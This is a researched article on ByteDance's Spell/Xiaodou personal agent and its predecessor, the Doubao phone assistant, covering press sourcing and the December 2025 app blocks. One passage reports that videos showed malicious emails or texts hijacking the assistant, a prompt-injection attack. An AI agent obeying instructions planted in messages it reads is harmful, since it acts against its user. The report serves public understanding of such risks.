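# Spell, the personal agent ByteDance was reported to be testing for Doubao

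## What Spell is, and what a personal agent does

Spell is the internal codename of a personal AI agent that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, developed for Doubao, its AI chatbot. The name became public on 29 September 2026, when the news site Sina Technology reported that Doubao staff had been testing the agent since April. Sina relied on one unnamed insider, according to a summary of its report by the Hong Kong agency 經濟通, *【ＡＩ】豆包將推個人助理產品* (2026). A day later, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026) added that ByteDance planned a separate app, tentatively named Xiaodou (小豆, "little bean"). On 24 November, ByteDance opened an app called Xiaodou to people with an invitation code.

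Xiaodou is very likely Spell under a public name, since both its name and the kind of product match the September leak. But the codename does not appear in 北京日报's *豆包“上新”，个人AI助力“小豆”开启公测* (2026), the newspaper Beijing Daily's account of the launch. Sina's insider had also said that the Spell team would build the final product with the team behind Doubao's chatbot, so the app may well contain more than the original project did.

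### ByteDance and Doubao

Most people outside China know ByteDance only through TikTok. It lost control of TikTok's US business in January 2026, when a majority-American joint venture took over and left it with less than 20%, according to The New Indian Express' *TikTok creator ByteDance goes 'all-in on AI' with chatbot, video generator*. ByteDance is far larger in China. In September 2026, its Chinese video app, Douyin, had 1.029 billion users, and Hongguo, its app for free short dramas, had 430 million. Doubao was third among its apps with 419 million, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile in IT之家's *报告称红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026).

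ByteDance launched Doubao, a chatbot like ChatGPT, in 2023. The company now also uses the name for other AI products, including an assistant built into a phone and an office tool called Doubao Work. The chatbot is China's most popular AI app, and its lead is growing. QuestMobile put it at 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok parent ByteDance plans tiered subscriptions for AI chatbot Doubao*, and at 382 million by May, according to TechNode (2026). By September it had 419 million, according to *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*, a summary by the journalist 杨 (2026). From March to September, its nearest rivals lost users, with Alibaba's Qwen falling from 166 to 158 million and DeepSeek from 127 to 123 million.

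QuestMobile's ranking covers standalone AI apps. It separately counts AI features inside other apps and the AI software that phone makers preinstall, which reached 783 million people in September. So the ranking shows only that Doubao leads among the AI apps that people choose to install.

The same data show that about 181 million people opened Doubao on 30 September. The average user turned to it 72 times that month for a total of 132.5 minutes, or less than two minutes each time, which suggests that people use it for quick questions. A personal agent needs much more from its users, who must give it standing access to their accounts and tolerate some unrequested messages.

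### Four abilities

According to *ByteDance's Doubao reportedly preparing personal AI agent* (Wu, 2026), Spell's core idea was to complete tasks for the user as well as answer questions. The industry calls such a system a personal agent. It combines long-term memory and access to the user's accounts with the ability to act in other services and to start tasks unprompted.

A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It works from its context window, the text it is given when it composes a reply. A personal agent adds files that outlast the conversation and hold facts about the user, settings and a history of the tools the agent has used. The software loads these files into the context window in later sessions, and the agent can rewrite them as it learns more. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on memory search in personal agents, treats this lasting personalisation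 as their defining characteristic, but chatbots now keep memories too, so the distinction is blurry. People who have used Doubao or Doubao Work can import what those products already store about their jobs and habits into Xiaodou, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *字節跳動推出小豆搶奪個人AI入口*.

When a user links a service account to the agent, it can use information the user never typed into it, such as emails, calendar entries and past orders. CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* says that the more access an agent has, the more useful it can become.

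An agent needs separate permissions to read an account and to act in it. With read-only access to a mailbox, it can find an invoice, but it needs further permission to reply to the sender and another to pay. Acting also depends on companies that ByteDance does not own, so engineering alone is not enough. City News Service's *Chinese Tech Giants Advance Ambitions in AI Personal Assistants* pointed out, the day after the first Xiaodou reports, that shops, transport firms and payment services may not want to hand their customers and transactions to another company's agent.

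Starting something unprompted is the hardest of the four to do well. A person's question to a chatbot indicates which material is relevant, but an agent that sends a message unasked has to work out what deserves one. 凤凰网科技's *能刷抖音、替人给商家打电话，字节小豆深度实测* (2026) draws this contrast after Xiaodou sent a reminder about a project that was already finished.

Memory only partly solves the problem. *ProAgentBench* (February 2026), a test of unprompted assistance that uses real-world data, compared models with and without records of the user's past behaviour. Retrieving similar past episodes raised accuracy by 2.4%, to 0.550, and accuracy in identifying the user's intention by 6.3%, to 0.332. A graph linking the user's habits to one another worked best of the methods tried. Newer models may do better, but a system that identifies the user's intention only a third of the time should ask before it acts.

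### Chatbots, voice assistants and office agents

Three Singapore government agencies drew much the same distinction in consumer advice issued on 6 November 2026. According to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents*, the agencies distinguished personal agents from chatbots because agents take actions on the user's behalf. Agents can connect to accounts and store preferences, and some keep working in the background when nobody is using them. A chatbot asked about cat food will compare brands, but the user still has to do the shopping.

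The "voice" in "voice assistant" describes only how the user gives a command. Older voice assistants carry out one spoken instruction, such as setting a timer. ByteDance's phone assistant does more. In an example from Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, a user asks for a car to the office, and the assistant confirms a commonly used address, picks a type of vehicle and starts the order. To do this, the assistant has to use stored knowledge of the user and act in another service, but the user still has to begin the task.

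Office agents are more similar to personal agents. Doubao Work, which ByteDance launched on 25 August 2026, breaks a goal into steps and uses various tools to carry them out. The journalist 卜 writes in *加入个人AI Agent大战！豆包被曝将推个人助理产品“Spell”，4月已内测* that it can operate a browser and a computer once the user has authorised it, fill in forms, and continue a long job on a cloud computer after the user's own machine is off. This is technically at least as ambitious as ordering groceries, but the purpose is different. An office agent produces a report or a spreadsheet for an employer, while a personal agent looks after one person's affairs, with no natural end to the job. The two overlap in practice, because Xiaodou can also connect to Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software for documents and calendars.

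### An example: reordering cat food

ByteDance's demonstration video for Xiaodou shows an errand that uses all four abilities. According to 北京日报, the app has a record of when the user opened a bag of cat food, uses daily consumption to estimate how much is left, and asks whether to buy more. After the user confirms, it places the order and sets a reminder for the following month.

Suppose the bag holds 2 kilograms, the cat eats 60 grams a day, and the user opened the bag on 1 November. The food will last 33 days, until 3 December. If delivery takes three days and the agent allows two more as a margin, it should bring up reordering on 28 November.

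| Step | Ability needed | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Store the date on which the user opened the bag | Long-term memory | Mentions the bag, or has given access to something that records it |
| Estimate what is left | Long-term memory, plus arithmetic | None |
| Send a question on 28 November | Acting unprompted | Has allowed the app to send messages |
| Wait for an answer | None | Confirms, changes or refuses the order |
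| Buy the food | Access to the shop account and action in the shop | Linked the account earlier; may have to approve the payment |
| Set next month's reminder | Long-term memory and acting unprompted | Can cancel it |

The user consents twice. Linking the shop account gives the app broad permission, which the user may have granted weeks earlier with no particular purchase in mind. Confirming the order approves only a specific bag at that day's price. ByteDance's description of Xiaodou, quoted in 站长之家's *豆包AI个人助理小豆开启公测 凭邀请码即可体验*, limits the app to the user's explicit instructions and authorisation. That limit is in tension with the promise of an assistant that acts unprompted, but the cat food errand shows how the app can satisfy both, by asking the question on its own initiative and buying nothing until the user replies.

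The confirmation step is therefore important, but users can easily turn it off, because many agents offer an "always allow" button. With it switched on, an error in the agent's memory can lead to an unwanted purchase, such as cat food the agent reorders after the vet has changed the cat's diet or the cat has died. The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* reports that the Singapore agencies advise people to approve each consequential action individually. They also advise setting limits in the app's settings, because an agent may not consistently follow instructions typed into a chat.

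Researchers have barely begun to measure this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that tests of unprompted behaviour check whether an agent recalls a stored fact in time, but not whether it still has authority to act on that fact or whether anyone can reverse the action if the fact was out of date. A bag of cat food can be returned to the shop, but another errand in the same video is to send off the final version of some documents before four o'clock, and if the agent sends the wrong file, it can't be taken back.

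The video is also ByteDance's own and shows the errand going as the company would like. People outside the company could not begin to find out how often it goes that way until late November.

### From internal test to general release

Spell was in internal testing when Sina wrote about it, so only ByteDance's own staff were using it. That is why everything in the September reports came from insiders. TechNode warned that the app's name and features might change before launch.

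Xiaodou is now in an invitation-only beta, although the Chinese term for it, *gongce*, means "public test". Anyone can download the app from the Apple and Android stores, but they need an invitation code to use it, and ByteDance has limited the number of places. New users receive some free usage and earn more by inviting friends. This is still a large change for outsiders, because journalists with a code could test ByteDance's claims within a day.

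A general release would not require the code. Companies often turn a feature on for some users before releasing it to everyone. On the day the Xiaodou beta opened, only some Doubao users found a new shopping section in the chatbot, according to IT之家's *消息称豆包灰度测试“豆包购物”，配有一级功能入口*. Xiaodou may reach the wider public in a similar way, because ByteDance says it will gradually bring the app's abilities into Doubao itself. The audience would then be Doubao's 419 million monthly users, and the current beta would be a trial for that release. Doubao itself began in August 2023 as a small invitation-only test, which iPhone users had to install through TestFlight, Apple's channel for unfinished apps, according to IT之家's *字节跳动抖音子公司推出 AI 机器人“豆包”，基于云雀模型*.

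### Timeline

- **December 2025:** ByteDance shows a technology preview of the Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153, a prototype handset developed with the phone maker ZTE.
- **April 2026:** Doubao staff begin testing Spell, by the account of Sina's insider.
- **25 August 2026:** ByteDance launches Doubao Work.
- **September 2026:** Meta releases Muse, a rival personal agent, in the United States.
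- **14 September 2026:** ByteDance launches the consumer version of the phone assistant. The first phone to carry it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, goes on sale two days later.
- **29 September 2026:** Sina Technology reports the existence of Spell. Reports of a standalone app named Xiaodou follow on 30 September.
- **11 November 2026:** Bloomberg reports that ByteDance plans to launch a personal assistant within weeks, as relayed by Exame's *Dona do TikTok prepara IA que executa tarefas no celular* (2026).
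- **23 November 2026:** Xiaodou appears in Apple's App Store, according to 站长之家.
- **24 November 2026:** ByteDance announces Xiaodou and opens the invitation-only beta.

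## What the press reported about Spell, September to November 2026

Everything the public learned about Spell before Xiaodou opened on 24 November came from unnamed sources. Many outlets ran the story, but nearly all the information came from five: 大厂日爆 (roughly "Big Tech Daily Scoop"), Sina Technology, the tech publication Dujia (读佳), the business news group Caixin, and Bloomberg. The others repeated these reports. Some merged two of them into a single claim, and one appears to have credited ByteDance's agent with features of Meta's agent.

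### A holiday rush, then a codename

The first report did not mention Spell. According to *还是别太期待国产Muse了* (象先志, 2026), word spread on 28 September that Doubao's product teams had received an urgent job over the Mid-Autumn Festival. They had about six days in all, with until 27 September to get the parts of a new product working together and until 30 September to produce a trial version for internal testing. 凤凰网科技 credited 大厂日爆 with what is clearly the same story. In that version, the teams had to rebuild a product quickly to compete with Muse, the personal agent that Meta had released three weeks earlier. Neither account explains how 大厂日爆 knew this.

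Sina Technology published its report at 12:30 the next day, under a headline marked "exclusive". It cited one insider, who gave the codename and said testing had started in April. According to 經濟通's account of the report, the insider said the team behind the Doubao phone assistant had led the project. Outsiders hadn't heard of it because ByteDance had held it back, citing the Doubao phone's release "and other reasons". The insider said ByteDance was now speeding up because Muse and another personal assistant, Instinct, were attracting attention abroad. The company planned to combine Spell more closely with Doubao and expected to release the result fairly soon.

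Sina's wording is more careful than that of most later articles. Its headline calls Spell the project's former codename, and the insider spoke of an "exploratory product" that would lead to a "new product". On a strict reading, Spell was the April experiment, and ByteDance was preparing its successor with a second team. Later articles mostly use the codename for both.

Two other business newspapers soon reported the story, apparently from their own insiders. STAR Market Daily (科创板日报) published a bylined version 74 minutes after Sina. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) wrote that its reporter had heard the news from an informed source on the same day, in an item republished in 东方财富网's *可灵AI Kling4.0开启内测；豆包将推类似Muse的个人助理产品｜未来商业早参* (2026). The three reports may not be independent confirmation, because their texts are almost the same, including how they describe the "exploratory product" and the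 reason for the delay.

The full STAR Market Daily item, which 财经网 republished, also shares Sina's conclusion that Spell extends the abilities built up on the phone "towards a standalone app form". Two reporters working separately are unlikely to have phrased this analysis identically. STAR Market Daily adds only that Muse and Instinct had drawn large numbers of downloads as well as attention.

Either the papers received the same written text or the later ones copied Sina, so together they count as one source. Only Sina specified that a single person was behind its report. The usual Chinese term for an informed source, *zhiqing renshi*, can mean one person or several.

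A shared text might have come from ByteDance itself, since companies sometimes brief several papers anonymously before a launch, but nothing in the reports shows that ByteDance did so. The story suited the company. On 28 September, its staff seemed to be rushing out a copy of Muse in six days. The next day, the press reported that it had been testing a personal agent since April, five months before Muse came out.

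The two reports give very different impressions of how much ByteDance had ready by September, but they can both be true. A team with an experimental agent could have spent the holiday rebuilding it into something closer to Muse, and 大厂日爆 described the task as *chonggou*, which means rebuilding.

### The name Xiaodou and the separate app

Dujia reported on 30 September that the product was named Xiaodou and that ByteDance planned to release it as a standalone app. Most readers got this second-hand. IT之家 (2026), a large Chinese tech news site known in English as IT Home, included the report in its morning digest on 1 October, crediting Dujia but not describing Dujia's source.

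TechNode's English-language report cited IT之家 but did not name Dujia, the source IT之家 had cited. Wu's article, which TechNode published the same day, mentioned the codename and the April tests in its headline, while the other article described Spell as a "standalone app".

Together, the two reports do not show that ByteDance had been testing a standalone app since April. Sina's insider said the tests began in April but did not describe the form of the product. The April version could have been a separate app, a feature inside Doubao or software that ran only on a specially equipped phone. The last is plausible because the phone assistant team was in charge. Dujia reported that a standalone app was planned for the release but did not say when testing began.

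Sina's remark about "a standalone app form" appears between the two claims, but 經濟通's version does not attribute it to the insider, and 卜 repeated it the same afternoon in an analysis of ByteDance's products. The remark describes where the project was heading and does not show what staff had on their phones in April.

TechNode reported the name and the planned app as new, and said "earlier reports" had linked the project to the codename and the phone assistant team. But on 1 October City News Service, an English-language outlet in China, stated the codename, the April tests and the planned integration with Doubao as facts, without citing a source. It also wrote that ByteDance would integrate Spell with Doubao's "conversational capabilities". This changed the claim by Sina's insider, who had said that the Spell project and Doubao's chatbot team would share responsibility for the product.

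### Caixin's insider

A source inside ByteDance told Caixin (财新网) on 9 October 2026 that the company had stepped up work on a personal agent before the National Day holiday, which begins on 1 October. Caixin reported this the next day in 关聪's *字节、腾讯紧跟Meta Muse 急推个人AI智能体*.

Caixin attributed only that point to its insider. The article's next paragraphs cover the codename, the April start, the two teams and the plan to combine Spell with Doubao. They cite no source and add almost nothing to what Sina had published eleven days earlier. The insider may have confirmed those details, or Caixin may have taken them from the September reports. The article is therefore stronger independent evidence for 大厂日爆's story of a holiday rush than for the April tests.

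The Sina and Caixin reports differ slightly. Sina's insider said that testing began in April, whereas Caixin wrote that the project began then. Caixin also reported that the phone assistant team was leading the new product, while Sina reported that this team had led the original experiment and that responsibility for the new product was shared. These may be differences of phrasing, but they bear on how much of the April project survived into the release.

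A larger discrepancy arose over when the tests began. Caixin wrote in one sentence that the project started in April 2026 and continued the phone assistant's direction in 2025, then added that "at that time" Doubao had already begun internal tests of a personal agent. Global Times, retelling the article in English, took "at that time" to mean 2025, which would make the tests several months older than anyone else had reported. The Chinese is ambiguous, but Sina's explicit date makes April 2026 far more likely.

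IT之家 also relayed Caixin's article on 11 October but added no new evidence about ByteDance. By then at least half a dozen outlets had mentioned the codename, but the April date still came from Sina's insider and from texts that closely resembled Sina's.

On 10 October, 象先志 asked why companies that had talked up personal agents before the holiday had still not released one. The deadline that 大厂日爆 had reported for ByteDance had passed ten days earlier, but it was for a version that staff could test. The lack of a public app is therefore not evidence that the report was wrong.

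On 12 October, IT之家 published *消息称腾讯将推出“元宝助手”App，布局 Personal Agent 赛道*, an article about a rival company's assistant. In the background paragraph, IT之家 said outright that Spell is Xiaodou and added that ByteDance had settled on the name Xiaodou over the summer. If so, ByteDance had probably chosen a public name before Muse appeared on 8 September, which would support the view that the product had long been in preparation. IT之家 gave no source for the claim, and none of the other reports repeats it.

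### Bloomberg, and who connected its report to Spell

Unlike the earlier reports, Bloomberg's report of 11 November drew on people who described a meeting of ByteDance's whole AI staff, at which the cofounder Zhang Yiming presented the plan. According to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), ByteDance intended to introduce an assistant similar to Muse within the next few weeks. For the first time, the plan was publicly tied to a named executive and a fairly narrow launch window. Much of the coverage was about Zhang's other remarks, on ByteDance's models and how far they were behind the American leaders.

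Bloomberg does not appear to have named Spell. IT之家's long account does not mention the codename, and Engadget's *ByteDance is reportedly working on its own AI agent* noted that Bloomberg's report gave neither the agent's name nor details of how it would work. unwire.hk's *字節跳動傳數周內推出 AI Agent 希望挑戰 Meta Muse 但追上頂級模型仍然需時* (2026) also listed the agent's name, how it would work, its supported platforms and its release countries as undisclosed.

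Other outlets linked the launch plan reported by Bloomberg to the codename reported by Caixin. Exame, a Brazilian business magazine, did so on the day of Bloomberg's report. The body of its article credits both sources, but the opening paragraph combines their reports without naming either. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans AI assistant similar to Meta’s Muse* (2026) cited IT之家's account of Bloomberg's report.

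The connection was reasonable, because ByteDance was unlikely to have two separate rivals to Muse almost ready for release. The app it launched thirteen days later also had the name that Dujia had reported. But the connection was still an inference, so it does not count as Bloomberg's confirmation of the codename or the April tests.

In its coverage of Bloomberg's report, Exame wrote that the product's commercial name was not yet public. ByteDance had not announced a name, but the Chinese outlet Dujia had published it six weeks earlier.

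### Voice and animated avatars

City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* gave the most detailed description of the unreleased agent. The outlet, which credited "local media", reported that Spell would have voice interaction and animated avatars, plan tasks across apps by itself, and integrate deeply with Seedance, ByteDance's video-generation model.

The voice and the avatars are almost certainly features of Muse, Meta's product. IT之家's account of the Bloomberg report introduces ByteDance's planned agent as similar in role to Muse, then describes Muse in the next sentence as a voice assistant with an animated avatar. A hurried reader could easily apply that description to ByteDance's agent. unwire.hk also attributed both features to Meta's product and wrote that ByteDance's was still a blank. Engadget noted that Bloomberg had not explained how the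 agent would work, which supports the same reading.

City News Service may have had another source, since it did not identify the local media. But other parts of its article are similarly compressed. It reported that ByteDance would invest up to $70 billion "over the next three years". IT之家 gave the same sum without a time frame, and reported that ByteDance hoped to narrow the gap with American laboratories in roughly three years. City News Service also called the plan an "announcement", although Zhang had been speaking to employees and the meeting became public only through a leak.

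The launch material gives the claim little support. ByteDance's feature list, as 站长之家 reported it, includes adding appointments and reminders by voice, but a voice-led assistant would do much more than that. The list includes no animated characters.

### A separate app or a part of Doubao?

Before the launch, reports seemed to disagree on whether Spell would be a standalone app. Dujia reported that ByteDance was planning one, while Sina and Caixin described a plan to combine Spell with Doubao. As late as 11 November, Exame cited Caixin for the integration plan and noted that nobody outside ByteDance knew how people would access the agent. Caixin's subheading contrasted ByteDance's earlier approach of putting agents into its existing consumer products with a standalone agent app such as Muse.

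Both descriptions proved right. Xiaodou was released as a separate app, and 站长之家 stressed that it was not a new entry inside Doubao. But it is closely tied to the chatbot through the memory import and the plan to move its abilities into the Doubao app.

The September plan to "combine" the two could have meant sharing teams, memories or features, all of which ByteDance could do while selling Xiaodou separately. The plan had never specified a single app. The apparent contradiction arose because readers took a statement about how the company would organise the work as one about where users would find the product.

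### Which claims the release bore out

ByteDance did not reply to Bloomberg's request for comment before the launch, according to unwire.hk and Exame. Engadget also asked for comment and wrote that the company had not immediately responded. The reports contain no statement from ByteDance on the codename, the April tests or the holiday rush.

The launch settled questions about what outsiders could see, such as the product's name and form, but did little to verify the claims about what had happened inside the company.

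| Claim | First reported by | Other evidence before launch | Position after 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff had tested an agent codenamed Spell since April | Sina Technology, one insider | Near-identical texts in two papers; Caixin dated the project to April without attribution | ByteDance has not confirmed it |
| The phone assistant team led Spell | Sina Technology | Caixin, without attribution | Not confirmed |
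| The phone's release delayed the project | Sina Technology | Repeats only | Not confirmed |
| Teams rushed to build a trial version by 30 September | 大厂日爆, source unknown | Caixin's insider confirmed faster work before the holiday, but not the deadline | Not confirmed |
| ByteDance would combine Spell with Doubao | Sina Technology | Caixin, without attribution | Supported: memory import now, with features to follow in Doubao |
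| The product was called Xiaodou and would be a standalone app | Dujia, source not described | Repeats only | Correct on both points |
| ByteDance chose the name in the summer | IT之家, no source given | None | Not confirmed |
| A Muse-like assistant would appear within weeks | Bloomberg, people familiar with a staff meeting | Sina's insider had expected a release "fairly soon" | Correct: it took 13 days |
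| The agent would have animated avatars | City News Service, citing local media | None; other outlets described Muse this way | Absent from the reported feature list |

Dujia did the best reporting on Spell. Its claims were specific enough to be proved false, and for eight weeks nobody else had independent evidence for them. It must have had good access to the project, or to someone close to it. Bloomberg's forecast was also right, although by 11 November the app was less than two weeks from release on Apple's App Store, and many employees would have known.

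Sina's accuracy is harder to judge. Its insider was right about a fairly quick release and a close connection with Doubao, and so clearly knew something of ByteDance's plans. The insider would probably also know which team led the project and when tests began, but the launch doesn't confirm either detail. Xiaodou would have looked the same to its first users whether ByteDance had started work in April or in July. The claim about the team is the more plausible of the two, because ByteDance had put a personal agent on a phone in December 2025, four months before Spell's tests reportedly began.

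## The Doubao phone assistant of December 2025, from which Spell grew

On Monday 1 December 2025, ByteDance released a technology preview of an assistant that could open a phone's apps and use them on the owner's behalf. It ran only on the Nubia M153, an engineering prototype that the Chinese phone maker ZTE sold for 3,499 yuan (about $495). Within a week, WeChat was logging the phone's owners out, Alibaba's shopping apps were blocking them, and ByteDance had switched off part of the assistant. According to Sina's insider, the team behind this assistant also led the Spell project.

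### ByteDance's assistant on ZTE's phone

ByteDance's Doubao unit defined the assistant and how people would use it, while ZTE's Nubia brand designed and made the handset, the M153, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's first Doubao-assisted AI phone sells out at $495* (2025). The M153 must still have felt like a ByteDance phone to its owner. A Chongqing newspaper reported on 12 December that people signed in with a Doubao account instead of a ZTE one and recorded "Doubao Doubao" as the wake phrase. In the same report, Qi Yingnan of the research firm Counterpoint described the software as ZTE's operating system with ByteDance's interface on top.

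Phone operating systems keep each app in a "sandbox" so that it cannot reach into another app's data. ZTE's most important contribution was to give the assistant on the M153 a way around this, a system-level permission called INJECT_EVENTS. Phone makers typically reserve this permission for their own system components, Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) explain in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. Experts told them that it let the assistant read the screen and simulate the owner's taps, and so control the phone.

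ByteDance therefore needed a phone maker's consent, because releasing an app through an app store would not have been enough. Guan (2025), in *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant*, reported that ByteDance was negotiating with several other brands and had no intention of making phones itself. Such deals could give it a much larger audience. Guan cites QuestMobile figures for September 2025, when the assistants of the six largest phone makers had 535 million users and Doubao's own app had 172 million.

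The prototype sold out within a day, and unopened units soon appeared second-hand for up to 4,999 yuan. ZTE's mainland shares rose by the daily limit, according to Pandaily's *Doubao Phone Assistant Technical Preview Debuts as First True System-Level AI* (2025). But ZTE had made only a small batch, for developers and enthusiasts, so the sell-out shows little about what ordinary buyers wanted.

The preview already had much of what defines a personal agent. It could act in other apps, and it had a memory. It could answer questions such as which seat the user had on last week's train, according to Scientific American's *The Her Talking Phone May Have Arrived*. It could also turn stored notes into reminders. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that the memory was off by default and that its contents stayed on the phone. The preview mostly did not start tasks on its own. The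 user started them by speaking, pressing a button on the side of the phone or using ByteDance's earphones.

### Buying something at the lowest price

The demonstration that caused the most trouble was a shopping errand. HK01's *豆包AI手機遭微信阿里限制？* (2025) describes a version in which the user asks the assistant to compare prices on all platforms and place an order, then does nothing more until the end.

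Suppose the user wants a pair of headphones. The assistant opens Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping app, searches for the model and reads the results. It then repeats the search in a rival shop such as JD.com. It compares specifications as well as prices, so that it doesn't choose a cheaper but different model by mistake, and it collects any coupons, since a coupon can change which shop is cheapest. Then it orders the cheapest pair. The shops do not have to supply data or agree to anything, because the assistant uses the same screens as a customer.

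To decide on each step, the assistant sends an image of the screen to ByteDance's model in the cloud, which returns an instruction such as a tap or a swipe. BestHub's *Inside the AI Phone*, which summarises a video examining the device, put the rate at one image every three to five seconds. If that is right, the assistant would send ByteDance between 36 and 60 images during three minutes of shopping.

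Guan reported that users had to confirm final payments manually, and HK01 reported that the assistant asked users to complete them by hand. ByteDance went further in its statement of 3 December, saying that the assistant would not make payments or pass identity checks for anyone. The company's white paper on privacy and security, which the technology vendor Phala translated in *Doubao Phone* (2025), also required a second confirmation for six kinds of high-risk action, including financial transactions, changes to permissions, irreversible operations and the handling of health data.

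This let users refuse to spend money, but only late in the process. Unless they watched the assistant work, they might first see the seller it had chosen and the price on the payment screen. By then it had searched several shops and claimed coupons in their name, without anyone looking at an advertisement.

### The first two weeks

On the evening of 2 December, owners of the phone began to complain that WeChat was disconnecting them, according to a news item on Webull. They saw a message saying that the login environment was abnormal. For most people in China this is a serious fault in a phone, because they use WeChat for messages and for many of their payments and bookings.

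ByteDance responded on Weibo, a Chinese social network, on 3 December. It denied any malicious hacking, confirmed that INJECT_EVENTS was a system-level permission and said the assistant used it only with the user's explicit consent. By 4 December, when Li and colleagues published their report, apps from two large banks were also telling customers to turn the assistant off. Alibaba's apps joined in around the same time, and UDN's *陸AI系統級控制權開打 騰訊、阿里禁豆包AI手機登錄* listed several of them on 7 December.

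| App | What owners of the M153 encountered |
|---|---|
| WeChat (Tencent) | Forced logouts when they used the assistant to run the app |
| Taobao, Taobao's instant-delivery app, Xianyu and Damai (Alibaba) | Refused logins, even when they opened the app by hand |
| Alipay (Alibaba's payments affiliate) | Restrictions on use |
| Agricultural Bank of China, China Construction Bank | A warning to turn the assistant off before continuing |
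| Honor of Kings (a Tencent game) | No access for the assistant, but the game still opened by hand |

On 5 December, ByteDance announced its own restrictions on the assistant, which 站长之家 reported the same day. The assistant would no longer farm points or collect the rewards that apps offer to attract real users. It would also stop operating banking and online payment apps altogether, where sensitive steps had already required the user's authorisation. ByteDance also suspended it in some games with competitive rankings, to keep them fair.

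These concessions were sensible, and ByteDance gave up fairly little by making them, since they did not cover shopping and messaging, the uses that most threatened Alibaba and Tencent. In the same statement, ByteDance asked for clearer, more predictable rules and, as China Daily (2025) paraphrased it, objected to a one-size-fits-all approach that denied users' legitimate right to use AI. The price comparison stopped working on Taobao because Taobao refused the phone.

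Rumours then spread that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives over data security and competition. A source familiar with the matter called the rumours untrue on 13 December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). Sacks, who visited Beijing shortly after the launch, heard from industry contacts that regulators were watching how the phone fared before deciding whether to intervene.

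### Security, or traffic and advertising?

WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action against the assistant and suggested that its security controls might have reacted automatically. This is technically plausible. In Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), the cybersecurity specialist Yeoh Chai Yeow explains that simulated taps leave patterns that platforms treat as bot activity. Fraudsters also automate accounts, so a system designed to catch them could catch ByteDance's assistant too. The timing also fits, because the logouts began about a day after the phone went on sale, which is quick for a decision by Tencent's management but normal for an automatic control.

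The banks had an even stronger case. Sacks reports that they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, which would make fraud harder to detect. An app may well detect that an agent is present without knowing which taps came from it, so this need not contradict Yeoh. Banks also have little search advertising to protect, and they let customers continue once the assistant was off.

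The security worry had some substance. In February 2026, videos appeared of a malicious email or text message hijacking the assistant. ByteDance replied, as 經濟通 reported, that the attack worked only if the user asked the assistant to read the message, but that is a common request. The company also said nobody had sent it a detailed report of the flaw and called the videos an organised smear campaign. It may have been right about the campaign, but it also said it had upgraded the assistant's protections against the method shown, which suggests that the method had worked.

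The commercial explanation is that an assistant that shops for people threatens Taobao's advertising business. Taobao earns money by deciding which products a shopper sees first and charging sellers for a better position. According to 萬 in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*, if an assistant chooses the product, the shop still handles the order and delivery but loses some of its influence over what people buy, and sellers start to wonder whether they should advertise with the assistant instead. ByteDance runs an advertising business and its own online shop on Douyin, so letting Doubao in would hand this influence to a competitor.

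Several people in the industry interpreted the blocks this way at the time. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer at the security firm Knownsec, told Li and colleagues that the fight was over who controls the gateway to user data, which internet companies treat as their lifeline. Xiao noted in *ByteDance tests AI phone OS ambitions with Doubao assistant on ZTE prototype* that Chinese platforms had blocked web crawlers before over concerns about search and advertising traffic. Tencent and Alibaba also had their own AI assistants, Yuanbao and Qwen, and Alibaba was connecting Qwen to its shops and services.

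The way each app blocked the phone is some evidence of the company's motives. The banking apps and Honor of Kings blocked the assistant but still let the phone's owner in. Alibaba's apps also turned away people who were tapping the screen themselves, which is much more than a defence against automated taps requires. An innocent explanation is that blocking a whole device is simpler and safer than working out who is touching it. Still, Alibaba had little to lose by blocking the M153, and UDN's account includes the error message but no explanation from the company. Security is enough to explain the banks' blocks, but a commercial motive is hard to dismiss in Taobao's case.

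Sacks mentions that a few weeks before the launch, users reported that Tencent might have blocked Huawei's assistant from starting WeChat calls. If it did, Tencent was guarding WeChat against outside agents in general, not singling out ByteDance. That would fit either a concern about security or a wish to keep customers inside its own app.

ByteDance's defenders thought the app companies' motives were irrelevant because the phone's owner had given permission. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, argued on Weibo that booking a car through the assistant has nothing to do with hacking or privacy, because the owner has authorised each step (环球网, 2025). Liu Xiaochun, a law professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily, more cautiously, that she considered such access a lawful expression of the user's wishes, provided that the authorisation was explicit and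 personal information was handled according to the rules. The app companies never accepted that the user's permission was enough, and by October 2026 they had formally refused to let the assistant operate 155 apps.

### Ma Huateng and the screens in the cloud

The best-known objection came from Ma Huateng (Pony Ma), the chairman and chief executive of Tencent. At the company's annual staff meeting on 26 January 2026, he said that using plug-ins to record users' phone and computer screens and send the recordings to the cloud was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible" (translated in Zheng, 2026, *Tencent's Ma Praises Alibaba's Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance's Doubao Phone*). Tencent firmly opposed the practice.

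ByteDance answered within hours. World Journal's *騰訊、字節交火* (2026) quotes its statement, which did not name Ma. The company said that the assistant used its abilities only with the user's explicit authorisation, encrypted data in transit, and followed a rule of "no storage, no training" when it processed screen content in the cloud.

So the two companies agreed that images of users' screens left the phone, but disagreed about whether this was acceptable. ByteDance had the stronger case on one detail. ZTE had built the assistant into the phone and granted its permissions, whereas "plug-in" suggests something attached without permission, both in Chinese and in Zheng's English version, "gray-market plug-ins".

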